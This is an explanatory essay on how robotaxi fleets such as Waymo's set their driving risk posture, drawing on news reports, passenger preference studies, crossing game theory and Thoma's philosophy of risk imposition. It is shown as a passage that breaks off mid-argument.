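# Whose risk tolerance should govern how a shared robotaxi fleet drives?

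## What is a fleet's driving policy, and who decides how much risk it takes?

A robotaxi is a driverless taxi that passengers book through an app, much as they would any other ride-hailing car. A company typically runs its robotaxis as a fleet, with remote staff who can speak to passengers and send help when a car gets stuck. Every car in the fleet shares the same driving policy, which is the software that turns what a car perceives into speed, steering and decisions to go or wait.

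Any driving policy accepts some chance of harm. Pulling out of a side street or squeezing past a parked van can end in a collision. A car can usually lower the odds by waiting longer, leaving more room or going slower, but then somebody loses time. A fleet's risk posture is the chance of harm its driving policy accepts in return for progress, comfort or traffic flow.

Human drivers vary widely in how much risk they take, but a robotaxi fleet has a single approach to risk. That approach applies both to the rider who is late for a flight and to the rider who would happily arrive ten minutes later. It also applies to other road users, meaning the pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles who encounter the fleet without having booked a ride. These people would choose different approaches, and the fleet can't follow them all, so somebody has to choose one.

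### The fleets

The largest American fleet belongs to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars in November 2026 (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026) and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026). By September 2026 it was carrying passengers in 13 metropolitan areas. Bloomberg estimated that more than 1,200 of the cars were in San Francisco, over 900 in Los Angeles and over 500 in Phoenix (cited in Herger, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, 2026). In California, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, or roughly 357,000 a week, according to state data (cited in Hubbard, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026).

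Tesla's service is much smaller than Waymo's. Its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles by early December 2026, while Waymo's had driven more than 200 million (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). It was unclear whether Tesla's total included supervised driving. In October, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) put Waymo's weekly mileage at seven times Tesla's.

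In China, Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September 2026 and WeRide had more than 1,800 at the end of July, according to Huxiu's *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (2026). Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the search company Baidu, had reached 30 cities by October and drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter, as 杨 reported in *百度Q3财报* (2026). Waymo, Pony.ai and WeRide together run about 9,000 cars, so three companies decide how cautiously all of those cars drive.

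### How the software chooses a path

Driving software repeats a loop many times a second. In the classic design, the loop has three stages: perception, prediction and planning. Some newer systems merge these stages into one large neural network, which still has to do the same work.

Perception combines readings from cameras and other sensors into a description of the car's surroundings. On many robotaxis, these sensors include radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The description might include a van 60 metres away, approaching at 30 mph, and a person standing at the kerb. Each item is somewhat uncertain, since what looks like a person might be a signpost.

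The car predicts several possible movements for each of these road users and assigns each movement a probability. The van will very likely carry straight on but may slow to turn. The person will probably stay put but may step out. Engineers have to choose how likely stepping out must be before the car stops. If they set that threshold low, the car stops for everyone who lingers near a crossing, and if they set it high, it drives past people who were about to walk.

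Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* columnist, tested this setting by taking one step off the kerb at San Francisco crosswalks to see whether Waymo's cars would stop for him. Often they did not. Waymo replied that whether a car stops depends on "signals of pedestrian intent", such as forward motion, and on the speed and closeness of other vehicles, and that a car might not stop if the cars beside it fail to yield. Fowler answered that California law requires a stop for anyone in a crosswalk, according to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*.

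Planning comes last. The software generates many candidate paths, each with its own speeds, works out a cost for every one and follows the cheapest. A much simplified version of the sum looks like this:

cost of a path = A × expected delay + B × discomfort + C × (chance of a collision × its severity)

A, B and C are weights. Only the ratios between them matter, because doubling all three leaves the ranking of the paths unchanged. C divided by A is the number of seconds of delay that the planner scores as equal to one expected collision of a given severity. A higher ratio makes the car drive more cautiously. Real planners have many more terms, but any planner that scores paths this way contains such an exchange rate, even if nobody wrote it down as one.

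Companies increasingly train the planner instead of writing the formula by hand, so training determines the exchange rate. A system that learns by imitating human drivers picks up the risk tolerance of the drivers who supplied the data. In reinforcement learning, the software tries out actions, mostly in simulation, and adjusts itself to collect more of a numerical reward. Engineers decide how much reward it gains for progress towards the destination and how much it loses for a collision or a near miss. Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) describes both steps, with pre-training building the basic skills and reinforcement learning in simulated traffic then taking the driver beyond the limits of human driving data. A trained policy is harder to read than a formula. Its makers choose the rewards and the mix of practice scenarios, but they have to test the result to find out how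 cautious it is.

The scoring usually operates within fixed limits. Engineers can set a minimum gap in oncoming traffic, a minimum following distance, or a minimum clearance for passing a cyclist. Raising that clearance from 1 metre to 1.5 metres gives the cyclist more room but may hold up traffic behind the car until the road widens. Engineers can also cap speed, which limits both how often crashes happen and how severe they are. A collision at 30 mph carries 44% more energy than one at 25 mph, because energy grows with the square of speed.

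Choosing the tests that a new version must pass before release is also a decision about risk. Waymo (2022) described testing in simulation, then on closed courses, and then on public roads with trained specialists behind the wheel who could take over. In 2026 it added ReD, a virtual human driver, to the tools it uses to help its cars avoid crashes (Dent, *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis*, 2026). Someone must still decide what counts as a pass. A company might require a new version to crash no more often in simulation than the previous version, an average human driver or a very attentive one, and each standard allows a different amount of risk.

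### One update changes every car

A robotaxi company can make its whole fleet leave bigger gaps by sending out new software, whereas a taxi firm would have to persuade its human drivers one at a time. Waymo (2023) also described its driver as able to learn from road events across the entire fleet, so that one car's difficulty at a roadworks can improve how all the others drive.

Mistakes spread the same way. Between 1 October and 6 November 2026, Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes at least eight times. On 6 November the company issued an update meant to reduce the problem, but a few days later three more cars entered lanes that cones had marked as closed, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Engineers call it a correlated failure when many cars make the same mistake because they share the same software. These eleven incidents came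 from one weakness in that software, rather than from separate lapses, as they would have with eleven human drivers.

California barred the cars from its freeways that month, and Waymo recalled the whole fleet. The remedy was another software update, and the taxis stayed in service, as Hogan explained in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. A change in driving style can reach the streets just as quickly, with no visible change to the cars.

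### Waymo's change of style in 2025

Such a change happened in San Francisco. For years, Waymo's cars had a reputation for extreme politeness. At four-way stops, they let others go first by not moving. Jennifer Jeffries, a frequent rider, would not take one downtown, and once sat in one for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. Her account comes from *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), a *Wall Street Journal* article that remains one of the fullest descriptions of the change.

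By June 2025, regular observers had noticed a change in how the cars drove. SFist (2025), drawing on *San Francisco Chronicle* reporting, said the cars began to roll at a crosswalk once a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road. Most human drivers do this, though it is technically against the rules. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco who had been documenting the cars, saw "a lot more anticipation and assertiveness" in them.

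The people Bindley interviewed that autumn had noticed the change both as passengers and from the street. Jeffries now rides downtown without hesitation and thinks the cars handle as well as an Uber driver, maybe better, though some of the gaps they take have startled her. Marc Schreiber was in a crosswalk and had just cleared the front of a waiting Waymo when it started to accelerate. He guessed correctly that the company had changed the programming. Sophia Yen was driving through a tunnel where she had never seen anyone switch lanes when two Waymos ahead of her did so in formation. In San Bruno, two police officers were discussing how human the cars had become when a Waymo made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They pulled it over, and a remote operator apologized through the car's speaker.

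Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", which was "really necessary for us to actually scale this up" in a city as busy as San Francisco. He said that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic, and that road rules sometimes conflict. For example, a driver should not cross a double yellow line but should not obstruct the road either, so a human stuck behind a stopped delivery truck goes around it, and Waymo's cars now do the same. Ludwick would not discuss particular incidents of rule-breaking.

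His colleague David Margines, a director of product management, told the *Chronicle* that engineers had been testing various behaviours to get riders to their destinations a bit sooner, and that the company's data showed the more human style had also made the cars safer. On this view, an assertive driver is predictable because other people on the road can tell what the car is about to do.

If Margines is right, riders gained time and nobody was put at greater risk. That is plausible up to a point, because a car that stops for no visible reason invites a rear-end collision, and one that hesitates at a junction tempts others to cut around it. But SFist noted that it had not seen the data behind the claim, and the safety figures that Waymo publicises compare the fleet with human drivers, not the assertive software with the polite software on the same streets. At the time of Bindley's article,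 the company reported 91% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or worse than human drivers have. By September 2026 it was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). A fleet could achieve either figure and still be running more risk than it would with slightly longer waits.

Hesitating less can save time without adding risk, but only until the car's hesitation no longer confuses anyone. After that, going sooner means accepting a smaller safety margin, so someone has to choose between saving time and keeping that margin.

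Both accounts suggest that Waymo's own staff made the choice in 2025, with engineers trying out behaviours and product managers explaining them. Neither account describes anyone outside the company taking part in the decision. Riders could respond by booking more or fewer rides, and Jeffries booked trips she would once have avoided. Schreiber had no similar way to respond, and he found out about the new setting when the car moved.

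### A turn across traffic

An invented example shows the kind of choice that remains once a fleet has made all the improvements that involve no trade-off. A robotaxi needs to turn across oncoming traffic (a left turn in the United States, a right turn in Britain). It waits for a long enough gap between two oncoming cars, then goes. Its engineers can set the minimum gap at six seconds or at five. All the numbers below are made up, and they are based on a fleet that makes a million such turns a week. That volume is plausible, since it works out at just under three turns per ride at the rate Waymo was giving rides in California in September 2026.

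| | Six-second gaps | Five-second gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crash per turn | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 4 million |
| Average wait per turn | 20 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Expected crashes per week | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Total waiting per week | about 5,560 hours | about 3,330 hours |

The shorter gap saves about 2,220 hours a week and adds 0.15 expected crashes, or roughly 13 crashes a year instead of 5. To a passenger in a single car, both effects look trivial, because the ride is only eight seconds shorter and the added crash risk is about 1 in 6.7 million.

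Accepting a five-second gap instead of a six-second one saves about 14,800 hours of waiting for each crash it adds. If the planner's weights count a crash as worse than 14,800 hours of delay, the car waits for the six-second gap; otherwise it takes the five-second one. Regulators have established methods for assigning monetary values to crashes and delay, but a company can ship either setting without doing so.

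In decision theory, a risk-neutral person picks the option with the best average outcome, however widely the outcomes vary. A risk-averse person will give up some average benefit to make bad outcomes less likely or less severe. Suppose a crash is exactly as bad as 14,800 hours of waiting. The two settings then have equally good average outcomes, so a risk-neutral person would have no preference. A risk-averse person would choose the six-second gap because it makes very bad weeks rarer. If crashes are independent of one another, the chance of two or more in the same week is about 0.5% with six-second gaps and 2.6% with five-second gaps.

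A person can prefer cautious driving without being risk averse in this technical sense. Someone who thinks a crash is worse than 50,000 hours of waiting will want the longer gap even if they are risk neutral. People can therefore disagree about the gap because they weigh crashes against time differently, or because they differ in how much they mind the spread of outcomes around the average.

Engineers would also be less certain of the crash rates than the table implies. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, if they switched to five-second gaps, they would need about 12 million turns without a crash, or twelve weeks of driving, to say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no worse than 1 in 4 million. Showing that six-second gaps meet 1 in 10 million would take thirty weeks without a crash. A company that updates its software more often than that is relying on simulations to choose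 the gap, and whoever sets the gap also decides how far to trust them.

The rider saves the eight seconds and shares in the added danger. A driver waiting behind the robotaxi saves the time too, with less of the danger. The oncoming motorist and the pedestrian crossing the side street take on extra risk, and benefit only if the smoother traffic helps them later in the day. The company completes more trips per car. As the customer, the rider may have a claim to set the level of risk, but nearly half of the miles that Waymo drives in California carry no passenger, by Hubbard's reading of the state data. On those miles the cars make the same turns with the same gaps, and everyone they could injure is outside the car.

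## How do riders and other road users differ in what they want and what they stand to lose?

Most research on how a self-driving car should drive is based on asking the people inside it, but only 5% of American adults had ridden in a driverless car by February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026). The share is presumably higher in San Francisco or Phoenix, but even there the fleet passes many people who have never booked a ride. Researchers know much less about what those people want.

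### What passengers want

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested whether people want a car to drive as they do. Fifteen students each drove a 9.6-mile course in a driving simulator. At a later session, they sat as passengers while the simulator drove parts of the course in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and their own. The researchers didn't tell them that one of the styles was their own. They scored every style for defensiveness, using measures such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed through a turn.

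On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own, but they tended to think the style they preferred was how they drove. Their preferred style correlated strongly with how they thought they drove (0.86), but how they thought they drove correlated less with how they actually drove (0.40).

The sample was small, at fifteen students, and the preference for more defensive driving was statistically clear on only two of the four tasks. On another task, changing lanes behind a slowing car, several students had driven more defensively than the study's defensive car. One of them, watching a replay of their own driving, said the car left more room than they would have.

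Later simulator studies have mostly had similar results. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), most participants preferred a passive style that shifted the car's position in its lane to suit the traffic, and many misjudged their own driving style. In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, 14 people adjusted the car's style with on-screen controls and often chose settings that differed from their own driving. Pan, Qin and colleagues (2026) report a more mixed result from a simulator study in *From perceived typicality of in-vehicle stylistic cues to autonomous vehicle acceptance*. People in a defensive car were more likely to press the accelerator, and people in an aggressive car were more likely to brake, which suggests that they wanted something in between.

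Paying passengers have different complaints from simulator participants, who don't have to get anywhere on time. Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, interviewed 18 people who had recently used robotaxis in Chinese cities and took 22 rides themselves. Riders found the cars too cautious. One in Wuhan said the car "keeps letting others go" and remembered seeing one stand still for more than half an hour. A rider in Guangzhou said other drivers cut in because the car would not compete for a lane, and added, "If you're in a hurry, you definitely wouldn't choose it."

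A third rider, in Chongqing, complained that the car drove perhaps another kilometre to make a legal U-turn where an ordinary taxi would have turned on the spot. He wanted the car to bend some rules in some situations, as long as passengers were safe. His condition did not cover other road users the car might meet while turning.

Some of the same 18 people trusted robotaxis more than human drivers because the cars were cautious and obeyed the law. Others felt anxious about having no control. Opinions were also mixed in a 2023 survey of 408 people in Phoenix and San Francisco, according to ITS Digest. Nearly 60% did not think a robotaxi drove any better than a human, and those who thought it drove worse mentioned abrupt, unnecessary stops.

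Passengers may like wide margins and smooth motion but resent caution that leaves them stuck, which could explain why their preferences in simulators seem to differ from those on the streets. An engineer can learn something about comfort from this, but little about risk. In the invented example of a turn across traffic, no passenger could have felt the difference in crash risk between the two settings, so a preference for defensive driving in a simulator can't show which setting someone would pick if they knew the crash risk of each.

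### How much riders differ

The evidence on age is thin because researchers have mostly studied young people. The students in Basu and colleagues' experiment were 18 to 31 and the riders Deng and He interviewed were 19 to 29, so neither group represents older riders, such as a 75-year-old with a bad back.

Temperament seems to affect how people experience automated driving. *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles* reported that people found a defensive style more comfortable overall, while those who scored high on sensation seeking judged an aggressive style more natural. In the 2024 study of lane position, anxious drivers were less relaxed during the ride and trusted the automation less. However, *MAVERIC* (2023) cites earlier work in which aggressive drivers preferred defensive automation even more strongly than other people did, so driving aggressively does not reliably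 predict wanting an aggressive car.

Unlike these traits, hurry changes from trip to trip. The Chongqing rider wanted a faster mode for when he was late and a smoother one for elderly or pregnant passengers. A fleet with one driving style will therefore sometimes be too slow and sometimes too rough for the same person.

Engineers could let the rider's needs set the driving style. *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* (2026) describes software that infers a passenger's state and passes the planner one of three objectives: aggressive, standard or conservative. In a demonstration that used the same traffic for each setting, the aggressive setting overtook earlier and made faster progress, while the conservative one kept larger margins. In one worked example, a passenger on the way to collect a child from school keeps checking the time. The software chooses "aggressive", although the passenger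 also distrusts the car and is watching the traffic nervously. The children and parents crossing the road outside the school have no input into that choice.

Other road users would bear some of the risk of a "fast" mode. In *PADriver* (2025), a simulated car in this mode gained speed and distance but was more likely to crash. Other drivers may also have to compensate for how automated cars behave. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) recorded people's opinions of automated cars during on-ramp merges. One person called them "aggressive, reckless", another thought the car could not decide whether to accelerate or stop, and some said they had kept their distance as a result.

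A company could let riders choose gentler acceleration with little effect on anyone else. But letting them choose a shorter gap in oncoming traffic would also increase the risk to the oncoming driver.

### Would riders accept risk to spare others?

Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, put a version of this question to a representative sample of the German public. They showed each participant a self-driving car travelling between two other road users and let them move it sideways in 99 steps. The closer the car was to one road user, the more likely it was to hit that one. Any collision would kill everyone involved. The overall chance of a crash was lowest in the middle of the lane.

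The researchers varied the number of people in the other vehicles, replaced one vehicle with a cyclist in some versions, and told some participants to imagine riding in the self-driving car. A purely self-interested passenger would stay in the middle, since a collision on either side would kill them. Participants instead moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it and towards the one with fewer. They did so about as much when they imagined being on board as when they were only watching.

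The sacrifice was modest. By the paper's regression estimates, going from equal numbers on both sides to five people against one shifted the car by about eight of the 99 steps when the participant was on board. Participants made this sacrifice knowingly, though. In a follow-up, 51 people were asked to find the safest position for themselves as passengers, and on average they put the car exactly in the middle.

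Age, sex and having no driving licence made no significant difference to where people placed the car. Neither did their attitude to risk, which the researchers measured by asking how much they would pay to enter a coin toss for €100. The average answer was €12.86, while a risk-neutral person would pay up to €50, so the group was very risk-averse on the whole.

The survey does not establish that everyone wants cars to handle risk in the same way. The car's speed never changed and nobody arrived late, so the survey shows how people would distribute danger, not how much danger they would accept to save time. Participants also never imagined themselves in one of the other cars or on the bicycle. Only 1,807 of the 4,104 participants answered both comprehension questions correctly and stayed in the analysis, which makes the final group less representative than the one recruited.

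Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan had reached a more pessimistic view of passengers in an earlier study, published in 2016 and reproduced with annotations in Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*. In six online surveys, they asked 1,928 Americans about unavoidable crashes in which a car had to kill either its own passenger or people on the road. In the first survey, 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, approval of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian averaged only 23%.

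The answers changed when the researchers asked about buying a car. Participants imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy each type on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more lives. Participants also disapproved of a law that would require such sacrifices. Bonnefon and colleagues called this a social dilemma, because people want everybody else to ride in cars that minimise deaths but want to ride in protective ones themselves. Deng and He mention a similar finding by Jia and colleagues, whose participants preferred robotaxis that put passenger safety first.

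Krügel and Uhl think people are more generous when they face a small risk than when they face certain death, just as somebody might enter a burning building if they thought they would probably get out. That may well be right, and a fleet deals with small risks every day. But the two studies also used different questions. The Germans said where the car should drive, which is close to the American question about morality, and the Americans were generous on that question too. The Americans were selfish when they chose a car for themselves, a choice the German survey did not test.

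Riders choose between robotaxi services rather than buying the cars. If they choose the way the American participants said they would shop for a car, a company competing for riders has a reason to favour the people inside its cars. But the company has some room to protect people outside without losing customers if riders' choices match how the German participants positioned the car. Only real bookings could show which group riders resemble, and only if riders knew how the services differed.

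### Who gains when the fleet becomes bolder

The table sets out the main effects of changing the risk posture. It covers only changes that trade time against safety margin.

| | A bolder fleet | A more timid fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Riders | Shorter trips, slightly more danger | Longer trips, more chance of getting stuck |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | Cars pass closer and set off sooner | More room, and cars that give way |
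| Oncoming and crossing drivers | More need to brake for a robotaxi | More chances to go first |
| Drivers behind | Shorter queues | Longer queues, and more sudden stops ahead |
| Police, fire and ambulance crews | Cars that try to get past a closure | Stationary cars in the way |
| The company | More trips per car, more crashes to answer for | Fewer trips per car, more complaints about delay |

Riders are often a minority of the people who gain from bolder driving. Suppose four cars with one person in each are queuing behind a robotaxi to turn across traffic. If the robotaxi takes a shorter gap in the oncoming traffic, it might save its passenger eight seconds and the people behind a total of 32. On a busy street, then, cautious driving can delay other road users more in total than it delays the rider.

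In extreme cases the delays are much longer. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a driver who spent 50 minutes behind two Waymos at an intersection before calling the police. One of the Chinese riders was in a robotaxi that met another at a turn, and the two cars faced each other for ten or twenty minutes, each apparently waiting for the other to move. Freezing like this is a malfunction rather than just a longer wait for a gap, but a policy of stopping whenever the situation is unclear gives a car more opportunities to freeze.

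Unexpected braking also endangers the driver behind. At 30 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 20 metres before braking. If that driver is following one second behind, the gap is only 13 metres, so the cars collide even if both brake equally hard. A rider in Wuhan told Deng and He that the robotaxi kept braking hard when other cars changed lanes or overtook. Deng and He treat this as a matter of comfort and give no crash figures, so their study doesn't show how often sudden braking causes rear-end collisions.

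Robotaxis can hinder emergency crews by driving too cautiously or too assertively. A car that stops in a narrow street, for example, can hold up a fire engine. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarised a CNN investigation into Waymo that found disrupted emergency responses as well as close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on a freeway near San Francisco so that debris could be cleared. A Waymo edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars until the officers closed it (Potter, *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*).

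The car may have misunderstood what the officers were doing. Even so, a policy that readily looks for a way around stopped vehicles will act on a misunderstanding when a more patient policy would wait. Waymo suspended its freeway service nationwide after California's freeway ban that month, according to Hogan. Riders lost time as a result.

### The crossing game

Other road users adapt when the company changes its cars' settings, which the discussion so far has ignored. Adam Millard-Ball, then at the University of California, Santa Cruz, analysed this adaptation in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). His analysis builds on chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

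At a crossing, the pedestrian can step out or wait, and the car can go or yield. The payoffs below are invented and are in seconds, with the pedestrian's first and the car's second. The pedestrian loses ten seconds by waiting, and the car loses five by yielding. A collision is as bad for the pedestrian as losing ten million seconds, or nearly four months. Counting in time is a common simplification. For example, *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) compares the time a car needs to arrive with the time a pedestrian needs to cross, about 2.67 seconds.

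| | Car goes | Car yields |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | −10,000,000, −1,000,000 | 0, −5 |
| Pedestrian waits | −10, 0 | −10, −5 |

Two outcomes are stable, meaning that neither side would do better by changing only its own choice. In one the pedestrian crosses and the car yields, and in the other the pedestrian waits and the car goes. The table doesn't show which will happen. *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024), which models a similar crossing, also always finds a stable outcome in which the car keeps its speed and the pedestrian waits. Local custom often determines which outcome occurs. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* points out that this is why residents of Rome calmly cross through traffic that terrifies tourists.

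A pedestrian can never be sure that a human driver will yield. If the driver fails to yield with probability p, the pedestrian loses an average of p × 10,000,000 seconds by stepping out and ten seconds by waiting. For a risk-neutral pedestrian, crossing is worthwhile only if p is below one in a million. Some drivers are drunk or looking at their phones, so p is usually higher than that and the pedestrian waits, often even with the right of way.

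A robotaxi that always yields when it has room to stop brings p close to zero. The pedestrian can then step out every time, and the car loses five seconds with each crossing. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change*, the pedestrian in Millard-Ball's model gave way to the human driver but crossed in front of the self-driving car. Other drivers can reason the same way, and Millard-Ball suggested in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) that self-driving cars might even cut in front of one another, since each could count on the other to brake.

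Whether this counts as exploitation depends on who ought to have priority. A pedestrian who steps onto a marked crossing is using priority the law already gives them. Millard-Ball also saw benefits, telling TransportXtra in *Self driving cars will pave way for people friendly streets says study* that cyclists might feel able to ride without separate lanes and parents might let children play on residential streets. Riders in dense city centres would lose out. Cities might respond with fences and jaywalking fines, or people might go back to driving themselves because human drivers would still get through faster.

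A fleet could also deter pedestrians from stepping in front of its cars by occasionally and unpredictably failing to yield. With the payoffs above, failing to yield twice in a million encounters would give pedestrians enough reason to wait. If the threat worked, few people would step out and few would be hit, but the company would have programmed its cars to hit some of those who did.

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, built a milder version of this idea into a real vehicle. In their model, each side becomes more likely to yield as the two get closer, but is never certain to. They suggest that the threat of a vehicle coming uncomfortably close may be enough to make people give way, even without the threat of a collision. Anyone who chose this method would still be using pedestrians' unease to save riders time.

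### How people treat robotaxis in practice

In Soni and Fox's experiment, 27 people each crossed 20 times in front of the vehicle, which had a top speed of 0.2 metres per second. The pedestrians had to step on every tile, which slowed them to match the vehicle. They won 57% of the contested encounters. We can infer little about real streets from that figure, because the experimenter kept the contests even by moving the vehicle's starting point closer after each pedestrian win and further away after each loss.

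A safety operator sat in the vehicle and could cut its power at any moment. Three crossings ended in an emergency stop. The participants involved said they would have been less aggressive without the operator, whom they had been testing on purpose. They did so because they were sure the vehicle would stop, as the crossing game predicts. In the model that best fitted all participants' behaviour, a collision was only as bad as losing three seconds, but a collision at that speed would hardly have hurt.

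Anecdotes from ordinary streets also suggest that some drivers take advantage of robotaxis' caution. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* describes a video in which Riley Rojas says she goes first at stop signs when she sees a Waymo, even if it isn't her turn, because she knows it will stop. The Chinese riders who complained of other cars cutting in were describing the same habit.

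The evidence on pedestrians is more mixed. *Pedestrians and cyclists perceptions of and behavioral responses to driverless cars* (2024) raised the possibility that people would jaywalk more and noted that few studies had asked them. Contrary to the game's prediction, pedestrians in *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* said they would be more cautious around automated cars than ordinary ones in every scenario but one. They may be cautious because the cars are unfamiliar, in which case they could grow bolder with experience, or because they don't believe the cars always yield.

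If so, they have a point, as the columnist Geoffrey Fowler found at San Francisco's crosswalks. Waymo's shift to more assertive driving in 2025 also looks like a response to the problem Millard-Ball described. Some people in Austin have noticed a change, and one said the cars were "15% more aggressive" than before.

Those who live with the cars do not all want the same correction, and one person can want two incompatible things. Cossette Drossler, a San Francisco resident who spoke to Bindley, doesn't want to sit behind a Waymo that comes to a complete stop on an empty street. She also doesn't entirely trust the car to judge when rolling through would be safe, although she does it herself. (Waymo says that its cars are designed to stop fully.)

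A bolder policy may discourage people from taking advantage of the cars, but only once they know about it. Residents of Rome learn how local drivers behave over many years, and those drivers change slowly, whereas a robotaxi fleet can change how it drives in one update. Someone who learned in 2024 that a Waymo would always wait may still step out in front of one, even though the company has since replaced that policy.

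## Should the car decide as its rider would or as a planner for the whole fleet?

A human driver decides one lane change at a time, while an engineer who writes a rule for a robotaxi fleet decides every lane change of that kind until the next update. The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues that the driver and the engineer may reasonably treat risk differently, even if they agree on the odds and on how bad each outcome would be. If so, a company can't work out how its fleet should drive just by asking what a sensible driver would do.

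### Whom the car acts for

*Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma, 2022) treats a self-driving car as a proxy that decides on someone's behalf, because the car can't answer morally for what it does. The "moral proxy problem" is that it is often unclear whose proxy the car is. It might represent its user or the driver whom the software replaces, or it might represent someone who controls many cars at once, such as their designer or a regulator acting for society.

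From the rider's perspective, engineers ask what the car should do for the person inside it in one situation, while from the fleet's perspective they ask which rule gives the best total result across a very large number of similar situations.

Writers on the ethics of AI often take the rider's perspective without arguing for it. Between 2016 and 2020, the MIT website Moral Machine collected answers from around the world on whom a single car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Thoma points out in an article for the London School of Economics that this approach assumes the decision has the same scope whether a person or a program makes it.

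Thoma groups users with the drivers whom software replaces, which makes sense for a private car because its owner would otherwise be driving. But a robotaxi replaces a taxi driver, not its rider. A passenger can ask a taxi driver to hurry, but the driver can refuse and is accountable for any crash. The rider's claim to decide how much risk the car takes therefore rests on being the customer and being in the car.

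### Why one person may play safe

According to the standard theory of rational choice, people should pick the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Driving software that scores paths by expected delay, discomfort and harm works this way. Thoma observes that software designed to maximise an expected score is risk neutral about whatever the score measures, and that designers seldom discuss this choice.

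People are often risk averse. Offered £100 for certain or an even chance of £300, many would take the £100, although the gamble pays £150 on average. The standard theory can explain this if each extra pound matters less than the last. In the seminar talk *Risk imposition by artificial agents*, Thoma supposes that the value of a sum of money is its square root. The certain £100 then has a value of 10, and the gamble has an average value of only 8.66.

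That explanation doesn't work for lives, because the third life saved matters as much as the first. Thoma imagines a rescue centre that can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team would certainly save one person. At the second, it would have a 50% chance of saving three people and would otherwise save nobody. Going to the second would save 1.5 lives on average, but Thoma thinks many people would save the one, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. For anyone who disagrees, she lowers the 50% to 34%. The gamble would then save 1.02 lives on average, and a risk-neutral centre would still have to take it.

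Thoma calls this "pure" risk aversion, because it remains even when every unit of the good counts equally. Her case for it relies on readers sharing her intuition. The German participants in Krügel and Uhl's survey were very risk averse about money, but people need not feel the same way about risks to lives.

Her driving example is set on a British dual carriageway. A self-driving car in the left lane approaches someone stumbling at the roadside, while a car with two people in it comes up from behind in the right lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing the person at the roadside. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills both people in the other car. Its own passenger is safe either way.

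Staying in lane causes 0.003 deaths on average and changing lanes causes 0.002, so a risk-neutral car changes lanes. Thoma thinks many people would stay in lane, even with time to reflect, to rule out killing two people. The intuition for staying seems weaker here than at the rescue centre, because staying makes it three times as likely that somebody dies. A driver who wanted above all to avoid killing anyone would change lanes.

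In this example, the risk-averse choice has more expected deaths, so risk aversion in the technical sense doesn't always make driving safer.

### The same choice 100,000 times

Now suppose an engineer has to write one rule for 100,000 of these encounters, with independent outcomes. If the cars always stay in lane, about 300 people die. If they always change lanes, about 200 die, in about 100 crashes.

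Chance could in principle reverse that order, but Thoma puts the probability of fewer than 250 deaths from staying at under 0.1%, and of more than 250 deaths from changing lanes at about 0.7%. An exact calculation gives 0.14% and 0.68%, so her first figure is slightly low, but this doesn't affect her argument.

Repetition matters because the expected number of lives saved by changing lanes grows faster than the random variation. With a hundred times as many encounters, the expected number is a hundred times larger but the variation is only ten times larger, because variation grows with the square root of the number of encounters. The last column below gives the chance that changing lanes would kill more people in total than staying, if the two totals varied independently.

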